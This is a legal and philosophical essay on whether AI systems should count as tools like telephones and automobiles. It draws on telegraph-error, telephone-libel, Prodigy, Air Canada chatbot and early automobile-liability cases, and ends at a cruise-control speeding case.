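# Are AI systems tools like telephones and automobiles? The tool classification of computing and its limits in law and morals

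## The argument that computers are tools

In law, and in most everyday moral judgement, a computer is a tool. When a bank's machine takes a deposit and fails to record it, the customer takes the matter up with the bank. When a program prints an absurd electricity bill, the utility company has to correct it. A customer who sued would sue the company, not the machine. The tool classification is the view that a computer system is an instrument, like a telephone or an automobile, so its effects count as things done by the people who use, own or make it.

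The tool view is older than computers, and it suits a machine that follows instructions a person wrote. It less clearly suits systems with autonomy, which here means the capacity to choose steps that no person specified and does not imply free will or consciousness. The main example is the AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal, usually by operating other software. The law has so far made no exception for such systems. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI is classified as an object everywhere the law has addressed the question. Opinion outside the courts is less settled. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found views ranging from "passive tool" to "digital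 mind", and four recurring difficulties, one of which was deciding who is responsible for AI's effects.

### The argument in steps

1. A tool has no purposes of its own.
2. Whatever a tool brings about therefore comes from the people who use it or who made it.
3. A computer is a tool.
4. So responsibility for what a computer does always rests with people.

In *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (1992), the law professor Leon Wein describes a Colorado case that illustrates the argument. A Mr Stagg deposited $608 at an automatic teller on 4 January and did not notice that his slip was dated 4 March. In April he received an overdraft notice and complained. A week later the bank accused him of felony theft, and he spent two days in jail. He eventually settled for $50,000, of which the bank's president paid $19,000 and its vice-president $1,000. The original mistake was the machine's,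 if it was anyone's, but the machine had no reason for printing "March", and it was people at the bank who had gone to the police.

The premise that a tool has no purposes is easier to accept for a hammer than for a chess program, whose behavior is hard to describe without saying that it is trying to win. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that blaming a computer, unlike blaming a gun, is just plausible enough to be tempting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and called computers "intentional systems", to which people can properly ascribe a kind of purpose. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that most philosophers still deny that AI systems bear responsibility, on the ground that such systems have no real goals and so cannot explain or justify what they do. The same paper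 compares them with infants and complex animals, which have intentions but are not moral agents.

The comparison with a dog preserves the conclusion that nobody should blame the machine, but it weakens the rest of the argument. A dog has purposes but cannot be held responsible for acting on them. If it bites a visitor, the owner may well have to pay, even though the bite was the dog's own act. Someone who accepts Dennett's sense of purpose can therefore still hold people responsible for what a machine does, but needs a reason other than the claim that the machine contributed nothing.

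### The instrumental theory of technology

The argument rests on the instrumental theory of technology, which holds that every device, however elaborate, is a means people use for ends they have set. The usual statement of the theory comes from Heidegger (1954), who thought it inadequate. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he observed that everyone knows two answers to the question of what technology is, namely that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. The answers belong together because setting ends and finding means to them is something people do. Heidegger found this definition "uncannily correct" even for modern machinery, but he objected that it misses what is peculiar to modern technology, which in his view presents the whole world to people as a stock of resources on call. A writer who cites him for the tool view is citing his report of common sense, which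 is good evidence that the view was common but was never meant as a defence of it.

In *The Rights of Machines*, David Gunkel calls the instrumental theory the "default setting" and quotes Deborah Johnson to show how it applies to computers. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computer systems will remain the direct or indirect products of human decision, however independently they come to behave. She argues that, like automobiles, toasters and playpens, they exist only because people make them and have uses for them.

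Johnson bases her argument on an account of action from moral philosophy, which sets five conditions. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act. An outward event occurs, such as a movement of the body, and the internal state causes it. The event has an effect on the world, and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers can meet every condition except the first. Changes inside a computer do cause its outputs, and an output can switch off a life-support machine. But she holds that a computer has no mental states and, above all, no intention to act, which she ties to human freedom. For example, two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman and a gun within reach, but only one of them decides to shoot.

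Some programs learn, and behave in ways that go well beyond what their programmers understand. An opponent can suggest that such programs have a freedom of their own. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the respect that matters morally. This is a fair reply to someone who is sure that computers are free, but it gives much less support to her own conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents, because the same uncertainty applies to it.

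Johnson also rejects the popular version of the theory, which holds that tools are neutral and only the user counts. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child, yet their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded under the child's weight. She concludes that moral assessment should cover the designer, the device and the user together. This amendment is important for software because developers decide much of what a program does before anyone uses it.

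The computer scientist Joanna Bryson bluntly defends the tool classification in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argues that people design, make, own and operate robots and determine their goals, if only by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. She concludes that legal and moral responsibility for a robot should be the same as for any other tool. The operator is ordinarily at fault for damage, but can sue the maker if bad manufacture caused it.

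Much of Bryson's case concerns what would happen if people believed that machines were not tools. Institutions would find it convenient to blame the machines they had bought. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, while sparing the chain of command. She also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station. When a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport, and the railway's duty to them has shrunk to what its machines can do.

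Bryson used "slaves" to mean servants that people own. She later told the podcast Imaginary Worlds, in *The Robot Uprising*, that she regretted the word because nothing can break its association with enslaved human beings. The title also obscured her view that it would be wrong to build robots to which people owed the treatment due to a person. In slides for IJCAI's *Ethics panel*, a session at an AI conference, she described this as a duty on makers to ensure that we have no ethical obligations to AI. Such a duty would be pointless if no machine could ever have a moral claim on anyone. Her view that computers are tools therefore depends on people continuing to build them that way.

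### Whose act, who pays, and what people owe the machine

If a computer is classified as a tool, then what it does counts as a person's act, a person pays for any damage it causes, and nobody owes it anything. In Gunkel's terms, the computer is neither a moral agent, which can be responsible for what it does, nor a moral patient, whose treatment matters for its own sake.

Whether something is property, who pays for the harm it does, whose act that harm is, and whether it can be wronged are separate questions. They look like a single question in the case of a hammer because the same answers always occur together, but this isn't true of a dog. A dog is property, and some legal systems make its owner pay for a bite however careful the owner was. The bite is still not the owner's act, and most people think it wrong to torture the dog because it can suffer.

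A legal system's success in deciding who pays for damage is no evidence that it has classed the right beings as tools. Roman slave law is an example. Wein recounts that in early Roman law, an owner whose slave had caused damage handed the slave over to the injured party, who could do as he pleased with him. Later, the owner could pay money instead. Wein remarks that the owner's liability followed easily once everyone accepted that a slave was the owner's property or tool. The rule was workable for settling payment, but it treated human beings as things.

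Mainstream theory supports classifying present computers as tools. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), current AI systems are moral patients only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. Lay judgements fit the tool classification less well. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a study in which participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They credited the AIs with low to moderate mental agency and very little experience, but rated them higher on moral agency and moral patiency than on either. The tool view implies the reverse, since a thing with hardly any mind should have even less moral responsibility. Some participants may only have been registering that the systems can do harm, but people still do not seem to reason about AI quite as they do about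 ordinary tools.

### Two comparisons: the telephone and the automobile

Telephones and automobiles are both tools, but comparing a computer to a telephone is different from comparing it to an automobile, and the two comparisons have separate histories.

A telephone delivers words that the caller composes. This makes it a conduit, a device or company that carries another's message without composing it. The disputes that arise are about attribution, the rule for deciding whose act, statement or knowledge something counts as. For example, if a buyer orders ten crates and a fault on the line changes the number to a hundred, the dispute is over whether the buyer has ordered a hundred. Any loss results from somebody relying on the words.

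An automobile increases the harm its driver can do, since a lapse of attention that would cause a bumped shoulder on foot can kill someone at speed. It is usually clear who was driving, so disputes are about how careful that person was, whether the car was sound, and who can afford to pay. Wein notes that when a car runs someone over, people penalise a human being rather than seek to destroy the car. He applies the same reasoning to the death of a Japanese worker crushed by a factory robot, which newspapers around the world treated in 1981 as something close to an uprising. The man had entered a prohibited area, and in Wein's view he might as well have stepped in front of a speeding automobile.

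So it matters which tool a judge or a philosopher has in mind. A program that emails an offer to a supplier can be compared to a telephone, and a program that steers a forklift can be compared to an automobile. An AI agent that negotiates with the supplier fits neither comparison well. It composes the offer, which no telephone does, and it can spend its owner's money while the owner is asleep.

### A hammer, a truck and a driver

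Most of the legal vocabulary needed for such cases fits into one small example of Wein's.

If one person hits another with a hammer, the person who swung it is liable. It would be absurd to say that the hammer "flew" out of one hand and "landed" on somebody. This reflects a legal distinction between subjects and objects, which Alexander and colleagues trace back to Roman law and the early common law. A subject, or legal person, is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. Objects hold neither. When an object causes harm, courts look for a subject behind it, and if they find none, they call the event an act of God.

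Now suppose that an employee on the way to make a delivery injures a pedestrian with the company truck. If he was looking at his phone, he is liable for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The American judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula in 1947: a person is negligent who omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury without it and L the size of the loss. Say that a brake check costs the company $200, and that skipping it leaves a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident costing $100,000. P × L is then $1,000, and a company that skips the check is negligent. Hand himself admitted two years later that courts almost never have such numbers, and that the formula mainly helps to direct attention to the right factor.

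A company has to pay for its driver's carelessness even if the company did everything right. This is vicarious liability, meaning one person's liability for another's wrong. The driver is the company's legal agent, someone with the authority to act for another person or company, called the principal, and to bind it. An AI agent is not a legal agent in this sense. Wein explains the rule as a matter of policy, since the employer has the money and the victim needs compensation. The truck did the damage, but it is only a tool, and nobody holds it liable.

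The remaining rules apply if the facts change slightly. If the brakes failed because they were badly made, the pedestrian can seek compensation from the manufacturer under product liability, which covers harm from defective products. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, and it makes owners liable for the harm some animals cause. The philosopher William Bechtel, quoted by Wein, contrasts this with morality, saying that playing a part in causing the harm may be enough for strict liability, but blame has to make sense as a judgement on what a person did. If the driver was an independent contractor, running his own business, the company that hired him is generally not liable, though there are many exceptions, including inherently dangerous work.

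If the company replaces the driver with software, the tool classification treats the software as equipment, like the truck. The result is awkward because vicarious liability depends on a wrong committed by an employee, and there is no longer an employee. The pedestrian must show that some other person was careless or that the product was defective, or else rely on a strict liability rule if there is one.

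Wein thought victims should be able to sue such machines directly, and that a machine might sometimes count as an independent contractor, even where this would shield its owner. Few lawyers have followed him. But the law has not always held only people answerable for harm. English law once required any object that had caused a death to be forfeited to the Crown, and a railway locomotive was forfeited on this ground as late as 1842. A locomotive could be sold, whereas software that counted as its own contractor would have nothing to pay with unless somebody supplied the money, which gives victims a good reason to prefer that it remain a tool.

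### Control and foresight

Wein's best argument for his proposal holds even if one rejects the proposal. He cites a 1991 trial in which a neural network, a program that learns from examples, diagnosed heart attacks in emergency-room patients. The network recognised 97.2% of the heart attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the physicians, who recognised 77.7%.

A hospital that switches to the network on these figures is acting sensibly, and so is the company that sells it. But the 28 need not all be among the 223. Suppose one of the 28 had symptoms that any competent doctor would have recognised. A doctor who sent this patient home would have been negligent, but here the software did it, and neither the people who wrote it nor the people who installed it were careless. Although the harm came, in the end, from human decisions, it is much less obvious that any human being is to blame for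 it. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a case where it seems that someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for blame.

Johnson replies to cases of this kind by imagining a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one it finds, and learns better methods as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She says their ignorance makes no difference. It only means that they are taking a risk by launching something whose consequences they cannot foresee.

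This is convincing for the worm, because whoever releases it intends to break into other people's computers, even without knowing the details. The hospital, however, intended no harm and chose the option that left fewer patients undiagnosed. Johnson summarizes the traditional account as holding that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee, so calling the hospital's choice "risky" is not enough to justify blaming it. The hospital could foresee that some diagnoses would be missed, but so can every hospital that employs doctors.

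The four steps omit the premise that a user or maker controls what the tool does and can foresee it at least in outline. This is so plainly true of a hammer that nobody bothers to state it. Alexander and colleagues make a similar concession about the law as a whole when they observe that the division into subjects and objects works best where the objects are predictable and under somebody's control. A court can still order someone to pay when control or foresight is missing, but it must then justify the order on other grounds.

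## The telephone: a device that carries someone's words

A merchant who sent a telegram in the 1880s could not control its transmission or foresee that a clerk would drop a word from his price. Judges still had to decide whether the message that arrived was his. They disagreed for decades, and some of their reasons are directly relevant to chatbots.

### Telegraph errors

In one case, a lumber dealer in Bangor, Maine, wired a customer in Philadelphia to offer 800,000 laths, the thin wooden strips that hold plaster, at "two ten net cash", meaning $2.10 a thousand. The telegraph company dropped the word "ten" from the message it delivered, and the customer accepted by wire. The two men discovered the mistake when they exchanged letters, but the customer insisted on the price he had read, and the dealer shipped the laths at $2.00 a thousand. He then sued the telegraph company for the $80 difference.

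The telegraph company replied that the dealer had caused his own loss, because he had never offered the laths at $2.00 and could have refused to ship them. Emery therefore had to decide, in *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1887), whether the altered message bound the dealer. He thought either answer would be hard on someone innocent, since a sender might be held to a bargain he never proposed, but a buyer might already have resold the goods, relying on the telegram.

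Emery concluded that, between the sender and the receiver, the sender should bear the loss, because the person who makes an offer can choose among several ways of sending it, while the receiver has to take it as it comes. The dealer therefore had to sell at $2.00, but he could recover his $80 from the company, which had not tried to explain the mistake and which the court presumed to be at fault.

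The rule had limits. A receiver who had some reason to suspect an error might have to check before acting on the message. A forged telegram did not bind the person whose name was on it, because that person had not used the telegraph.

English judges took the opposite view in *Henkel v Pape*, holding that a sender was not responsible for a message the telegraph company had carelessly altered. A note in the *Harvard Law Review Volume 1* contrasts the case with *Ayer*. The fullest American argument for the English position is in the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Pepper v. Telegraph Co* (1889). Dealers in Memphis had quoted rib meat to brokers in Birmingham, Alabama, at $6.60 per hundred pounds, but the telegram the brokers received said $6.30. The brokers ordered 25,000 pounds and refused to pay more than $1,575, which left the sellers $75 short.

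The Tennessee judges reasoned that two people who have read different words have not agreed to anything. They also saw no reason why hiring a telegraph company should make it the sender's legal agent. A sender has no say in how the company does its work, so the judges classed the company as an independent contractor and did not hold the sender responsible for its carelessness. The receiver knows he is holding the company's copy of a message, and he can sue the company if he acts on a bad copy.

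An example with invented numbers shows who bears the loss under each rule. A dealer wires a gunmaker for three rifles at £5 each, but the telegraph garbles the order and the gunmaker sends fifty. The dealer doesn't need the other 47, which now resell for only £4 each, so someone loses £47. Under the American rule, the dealer has bought all fifty rifles. He owes £250 and resells the surplus for £188, so he has paid £62 for three rifles worth £15. Under the English rule, he owes at most £15, and the gunmaker bears the £47 loss on the other 47.

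The sender or recipient who bears the loss may be able to recover it from the telegraph company if its clerks were careless. The choice of rule therefore matters most when nobody was careless, or when the company's printed terms limit its liability. Western Union's form limited its liability to the price of the telegram unless the sender paid 50% more to have the message repeated back. Emery refused to enforce this term because he saw no reason why customers should pay extra to guard against the company's own negligence, but he admitted that courts in many other states enforced it. In those states, the American rule could leave a sender with the whole loss.

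Who "chose" the telegraph is also less clear than Emery made it sound. In the Tennessee case, the Birmingham brokers had wired first to ask for a quotation. The judges observed that, on one reading of the older decisions, this made the telegraph company the brokers' agent when it carried the answer back.

Most American courts still sided with Emery. McCulloch, in *Des Arc Oil Mill v. Western Union Telegraph Company* (1918), cited eight decisions for holding the sender to the altered message and three against. That count somewhat overstates the majority, because the Tennessee judges had already examined three of the eight and found that none had really decided the point. McCulloch's case involved 850 tons of cotton seed. The seller offered it in code at $64 a ton, and a telegraph operator substituted a similar code word that meant $63. The buyer accepted by telephone within minutes, and neither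 party mentioned the price.

All these disputes began with a text that a person had written, so a judge could compare the lumber dealer's form with the telegram delivered in Philadelphia and see exactly what had gone wrong. The only question was who should bear the loss. The American rule held the sender to words he had neither written nor foreseen because he had chosen the device, a result no one would expect if the telegraph were simply a conduit.

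### Why a telephone company does not publish what callers say

In the telegraph cases, the device altered the message. A different problem arises when the device delivers the words accurately but they are defamatory, meaning that they are false and damage someone's reputation. A person who didn't make up a defamatory statement can still be liable for publishing it, which in law means communicating it to someone other than the victim. The victim may therefore want to sue whoever carried the message as well as whoever composed it.

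Leroy Anderson was a bishop of the Church of God in Christ, with 65 churches in western New York. In 1969 Donald Jackson used a weekly radio program in Buffalo to urge listeners to call two telephone numbers, where they heard a recording that accused Anderson of, among other things, fathering children by women and girls in his church. The telephone company had leased Jackson the equipment that played the recording. Anderson took the company a letter from the county's social services department, which had no record of him as an alleged father. An area manager listened to the message, read the letter, and said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but Jackson added more allegations.

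Anderson sued the company in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co*. The trial judge dismissed his claim, but an appeal court revived it on the ground that the company, once warned, had shown reckless disregard for whether the recordings were false. The state's highest court later reversed that decision, adopting the opinion of Witmer, one of the dissenters.

Witmer first compared the telephone to the telegraph. One telegraph clerk passes the sender's message to a second clerk, who passes it to the recipient, so the company's own employees communicate the message. A telephone caller speaks directly to the listener, and no employee is involved. Witmer thought the telephone company was in the same position as someone who rents out a typewriter or a loudspeaker. Such a person takes no part in preparing the message, has no control over it, and assumes no responsibility for it, even if somebody tells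 him what it contains.

Witmer also argued that even if the company did publish Jackson's messages, it should have a qualified privilege, which would protect it unless it acted in bad faith or had reason to know that the caller had no right to make the statement. Otherwise the bishop could sue the company for leaving the line connected, and Jackson could sue it for cutting him off. The company would have to investigate every complaint about what its subscribers were saying, and Witmer did not want a telephone company deciding which political messages were true.

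In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974), two judges of New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, thought it unnecessary to go beyond the first point. Judge Gabrielli observed in a concurring opinion that nobody would hold IBM liable because a customer had typed a libel on one of its leased typewriters, or Xerox because a customer had copied one. He added that the telephone company had even less control, since as a public utility it had to serve anyone with a lawful use for a telephone. Newspapers, broadcasters and telegraph companies were different because they took some part in putting the information out.

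This was a setback for the bishop, who had already tried the police and asked about an injunction before he turned to the telephone company, but he could still sue Jackson for damages. Gabrielli concluded that Jackson had published the libel. The comparison with a typewriter is convincing largely because everyone knew the words were Jackson's.

### From telephone calls to email

Twenty-five years later the same court extended this reasoning to computers. In September 1994 someone opened accounts with Prodigy, an early internet provider, in the name of Alexander Lunney, a teenage Boy Scout. The impostor posted two vulgar messages on a Prodigy bulletin board and emailed a death threat to a local scoutmaster. The police soon accepted that Lunney had nothing to do with it. Prodigy closed the accounts and apologised, but Lunney sued, saying the company had let a stranger make him look like the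 author.

In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1999), Judge Rosenblatt of the New York Court of Appeals described email as a hybrid of the telephone call and the posted letter, and thought the old doctrines fitted it comfortably. Nobody expects a telephone company to supervise its subscribers' conversations, and he saw Prodigy's role in transmitting email as much the same. Prodigy was "merely a conduit" and had not published the threatening email at issue. Even if it had, the privilege that protects telephone and telegraph companies would have applied, because the public would gain nothing from forcing a provider to screen millions of emails.

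Bulletin boards were harder to classify, since some resembled a newspaper's editorial page more than a telephone line. Prodigy reserved the right to screen postings and could exclude certain vulgarities. The court held that this did not make it the publisher of the millions of messages it had taken no part in sending, but left open whether another operator might be involved closely enough to be a publisher. It also rejected the argument that Prodigy should have checked the identity of everyone who opened an account, a duty that would have exposed providers to claims from countless people harmed by strangers.

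Lunney's case shows that when a service is a conduit, the victim may have nobody to sue. Nobody identified the impostor, and Lunney abandoned the claim against him. The court could still confidently attribute the threat to the impostor rather than Prodigy, because attribution requires only that such a person existed, not that anyone could find him.

Congress had meanwhile passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of a third party's words. Prodigy asked for its protection, but the court declined to decide whether the statute applied to messages from 1994. *Dodging the Communications Decency Act when Analyzing Libel Liability of On-line Services* (1999) criticises the lower court for also avoiding the statute, and calls that court's comparison with common carriers unwise. Relying on the statute instead would not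 have helped Lunney, since both the statute and the comparison protect a service only for somebody else's words.

### A chatbot on an airline's website

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

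Moffatt flew at full price, applied for a refund within a week, and spent several months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but still refused a refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim for $880.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance had caused a loss.

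Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information given by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, the argument would also have excused the airline for whatever its call-centre staff told customers, which is the opposite of vicarious liability. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". The airline may have meant to make a narrower claim.

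Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on its site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The link led to a page with the correct information, but the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never supplied a copy.

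Moffatt recovered somewhat less than the claim. The airline's staff had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way, to which Rivers added taxes and charges, so that the two flights should have cost $979.48. He subtracted this from the $1,630.36 he took Moffatt to have paid and awarded the difference of $650.88 in Canadian dollars. With interest and fees the total was $812.02. (The two fares listed earlier in the decision actually add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to be owed another $10.)

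The tool classification predicts this result, and most people would think it fair. But the decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), introducing *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to an academic mailing list, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as a small step from earlier law on people's liability for tools they had programmed in advance.

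The chatbot may not even have composed the answer about the 90 days. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. If the answer was a stock reply that an employee had typed in and forgotten to correct, then the airline wrote the words itself and the chatbot only displayed them. Rivers did not need to ask, because in his view the airline was responsible either way.

His view is close to Emery's. The airline, like the lumber dealer, chose the means of communication, and the person at the other end had to rely on the message as received. Emery's limits also apply. If the chatbot had offered a flight to Toronto for one dollar, a customer acting in good faith would have had reason to suspect a mistake, but a 90-day refund period looks like an ordinary airline rule.

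The English rule would have suited Air Canada better. The airline had a written policy on one page and its chatbot garbled it, so the airline could have argued that it was responsible only for the policy as written. But the Tennessee judges thought it fair to release the sender partly because the receiver could sue the telegraph company, and a customer cannot sue a chatbot. If an outside firm had supplied the chatbot, the airline might have called that firm an independent contractor. However, visitors to an airline's website generally don't know who built the chat window, whereas a person who opens a telegram knows that another company has handled the message.

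### Words that nobody composed

Air Canada's chatbot misstated a policy that actually existed. A harder case is a version of the bishop's story in which callers to the two Buffalo numbers reach a program that answers questions about local clergy instead of a recording. When a caller asks about the bishop, the program generates a fluent and entirely false account of his illegitimate children. Nobody recorded this account or asked for anything false, and no one at the firm that runs the service has heard it.

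Witmer gave two reasons for saying that the telephone company had not published Jackson's recording. None of its employees had passed the message on, and the company had taken no part in preparing it. These two tests give the same result for a telephone company but different results for the firm. No employee of the firm has passed anything on, so by the first test it is even more passive than a telegraph office. By the second test it looks like a publisher, because its equipment alone prepared the message. The second test seems better, because the first would let a newspaper escape liability by replacing its reporters and editors with software.

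So no one fills Jackson's role, and the conduit comparison depends on someone filling it. In some cases the caller does. If the caller had asked the program for a leaflet accusing the bishop of adultery and then handed out copies, the caller would have published the libel, and the firm would be in much the same position as IBM with its typewriter. But a caller who only asked who the bishop was is the audience, and it would be strange to call them the author of a story they had just learned from the program.

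The other candidates are the people who wrote the text the program learned from. A firm that wanted section 230's protection for generated text would need to identify a third party whose speech it was. The argument that the speech belongs to these writers is reasonable when a program reproduces a passage from somebody's web page, and weaker when it summarises the page and gets it wrong. It is very weak in the bishop's case, because the program may have learned the words "bishop" and "illegitimate" from millions of people without any of them having made the accusation.

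A defender of the tool classification can reply that the firm is the speaker, because it put the program on the line and invited the public to call, so there is no need to look for a hidden author. Rivers reasoned this way about Air Canada, and Emery applied the same idea to the lumber dealer before computers existed. Not knowing the particular sentence does not excuse the firm, since the dealer in Bangor did not know what price had reached Philadelphia either. The firm might recover its losses from whoever supplied the model, as the dealer recovered his from Western Union.

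The lumber dealer is an imperfect model, though, because Emery bound him for the benefit of a buyer who was relying on his offer. The bishop did not deal with the firm or rely on anything it told him. A better reason for holding the firm to the program's words is that the firm alone decided to offer the service and can change or withdraw it.

Attributing the words to the firm does not always settle who pays for a mistake. In contract it nearly does. Emery's dealer had to honour the altered price although he had not been careless. Negligent misrepresentation also requires a failure to take reasonable care, and Rivers found such a failure without any evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested its chatbot. Suppose an airline had tested its chatbot on ten thousand questions about fares and corrected every mistake it found, but the chatbot then gave one customer a wrong answer that nothing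 in the tests had suggested. The answer would still be the airline's statement, but it would be much harder to call the airline negligent, and the customer might have to bear the loss.

The bishop could be worse off against the firm than against Jackson. Witmer regarded him as a public figure, and under American constitutional law a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Both tests concern the publisher's state of mind. A court could ask Jackson where he got his information, but nobody at the firm had any belief about the bishop's children. The bishop could argue that offering the service at all was reckless, but he would then need evidence of how often the program invents such stories and what the firm knew about it. A firm that had tested the program carefully would have a good answer.

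The bishop's case against a firm that runs its own program improves once he complains. In 1974, showing the telephone company his letter made no difference, because the words were Jackson's and the company had a duty to keep serving its subscribers. A firm that runs its own program can claim neither excuse. If he shows it the same letter and the program repeats the story the following week, the firm can no longer say that it did not foresee the words. But his complaint does not help with the callers who heard the story before he found out.

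## The automobile: from the driver's machine to the driverless car

In the early years of motoring, judges disagreed about what kind of thing a car was, and this affected whether the owner had to pay damages when somebody else drove it badly. Unlike telephone cases, automobile cases rarely require courts to decide whose words did the harm.

### Vicious bulls and canary birds

On a September evening in 1905, a boy named Branch Lewis was watching other children skate in an Atlanta street. According to his mother, Percy Pybus, who was nineteen and had no licence, drove into the children at a reckless speed and killed Branch. The car belonged to Martin Amorous, who kept it at a garage. Mrs Lewis sued Amorous and the two men who ran the garage, but not Pybus.

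She argued first that the defendants had made Pybus their agent by letting him take the car. Judge Powell (1907), in *Lewis v. Amorous*, replied that lending someone a car does not make him the lender's legal agent. Powell cited a New York case in which a chauffeur had taken his employer's car out for his own pleasure, against express instructions, and even the employer was not liable for the accident.

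Her second argument was that the law should class automobiles with ferocious animals, whose owners have special duties. Powell answered that the thing to fear was "the ferocity of those who drive them". He added that some Georgia judges had ridden in a car and knew that it was sometimes hard to make it move at all. Unlike a bad dog or a vicious bull, a car was usually harmless until a person intervened. In this case the person was Pybus, whom a criminal court had already convicted of involuntary manslaughter. The owner and the garage were too remote from the death to be liable.

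Thirteen years later, the Florida Supreme Court started from the same observation in *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920) and reached the opposite result. The oil company conceded that the driver of its car had negligently injured Louis Anderson, but denied responsibility for the driver. The court agreed that cars in a garage are "almost as harmless as canary birds", unlike wild animals and high explosives, which can injure people without anyone's immediate help. But it thought courts that considered only this difference were judging the car as a machine at rest. It upheld Anderson's $7,500 award because a car on a public road was a "dangerous instrumentality", and an owner who entrusted it to someone else was liable for that person's negligence.

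The court relied on mortality figures. Xenophon Huddy's textbook on automobile law had denied that cars were dangerous machines, and its first edition cited the Chicago coroner's records for 1905, in which automobiles accounted for only five of 3,482 deaths. By 1919, cars were killing 420 people a year in the surrounding county, about twice as many as the railroads. The court noticed that Huddy's later editions dropped the 1905 figures but kept the conclusion.

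Florida's rule was broad. In *Herr v. Butler* (1931), the owner was liable even though the driver was neither her employee nor a member of her household. The Florida Supreme Court was still applying the doctrine in 2012, by which time it also covered some other motor vehicles. The owner could be liable without having done anything wrong, but the doctrine always required that the driver had been careless.

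### Makers, licences and insurance

Manufacturers' duty of care also expanded during this period. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer but could have found the fault by inspecting it. Under the usual rule, a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to the buyer it had dealt with, except for a few especially dangerous goods such as poisons. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals extended the duty to anyone the maker could expect to use the car, because a carelessly made car would be dangerous. He pointed out that the old rule protected the dealer, who was almost the only person who could be expected not to drive the car.

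Legislatures regulated drivers and insurance. Atlanta already had an ordinance on driving licences when Pybus took the car. Powell noted that a British act of 1903 sometimes made people responsible for permitting illegal use of a car, but that Georgia had no such statute. Liability insurance became compulsory in Massachusetts in 1927 and in Britain in 1930, so a victim could recover from an insurer even if the driver was poor.

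A court that calls a car a tool has decided very little about who pays for an injury. Depending on the place and the decade, an injured pedestrian might have a claim against the driver, the owner, the maker or an insurer. Florida could treat cars almost as severely as explosives without suggesting that a car had done anything wrong. The objection that AI is too dangerous to count as a tool is therefore weak, since the law has long had stringent special rules for dangerous tools.

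Most of these rules, however, assumed a driver. Licensing tests the driver's competence, a car owner in Florida is liable for the driver's negligence, and ordinary motor insurance pays when the driver or owner is liable. Of these rules, only the maker's duty would work much as before if nobody drove.

### Cruise control

Engineers began automating parts of the pilot's and driver's jobs long before anyone built a driverless car. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic stabiliser for aeroplanes in 1914, and Chrysler sold cruise control in 1958 under the name "Auto-pilot". Both devices left a person in charge. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history by Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang, finds that the law kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the human's work. It therefore concludes that a legal crisis over driverless cars is unlikely, but argues that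 the rules should take more account of designers and engineers.

In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas driver appealed his speeding conviction, saying that his cruise control had stuck and accelerated the car past the limit while he tried to switch it off. The court upheld the conviction. It distinguished the failure of brakes, which a driver cannot do without, from the failure of a convenience he had chosen to use. The court reasoned that by switching on the cruise control he had handed part of his control to a device but remained the driver.

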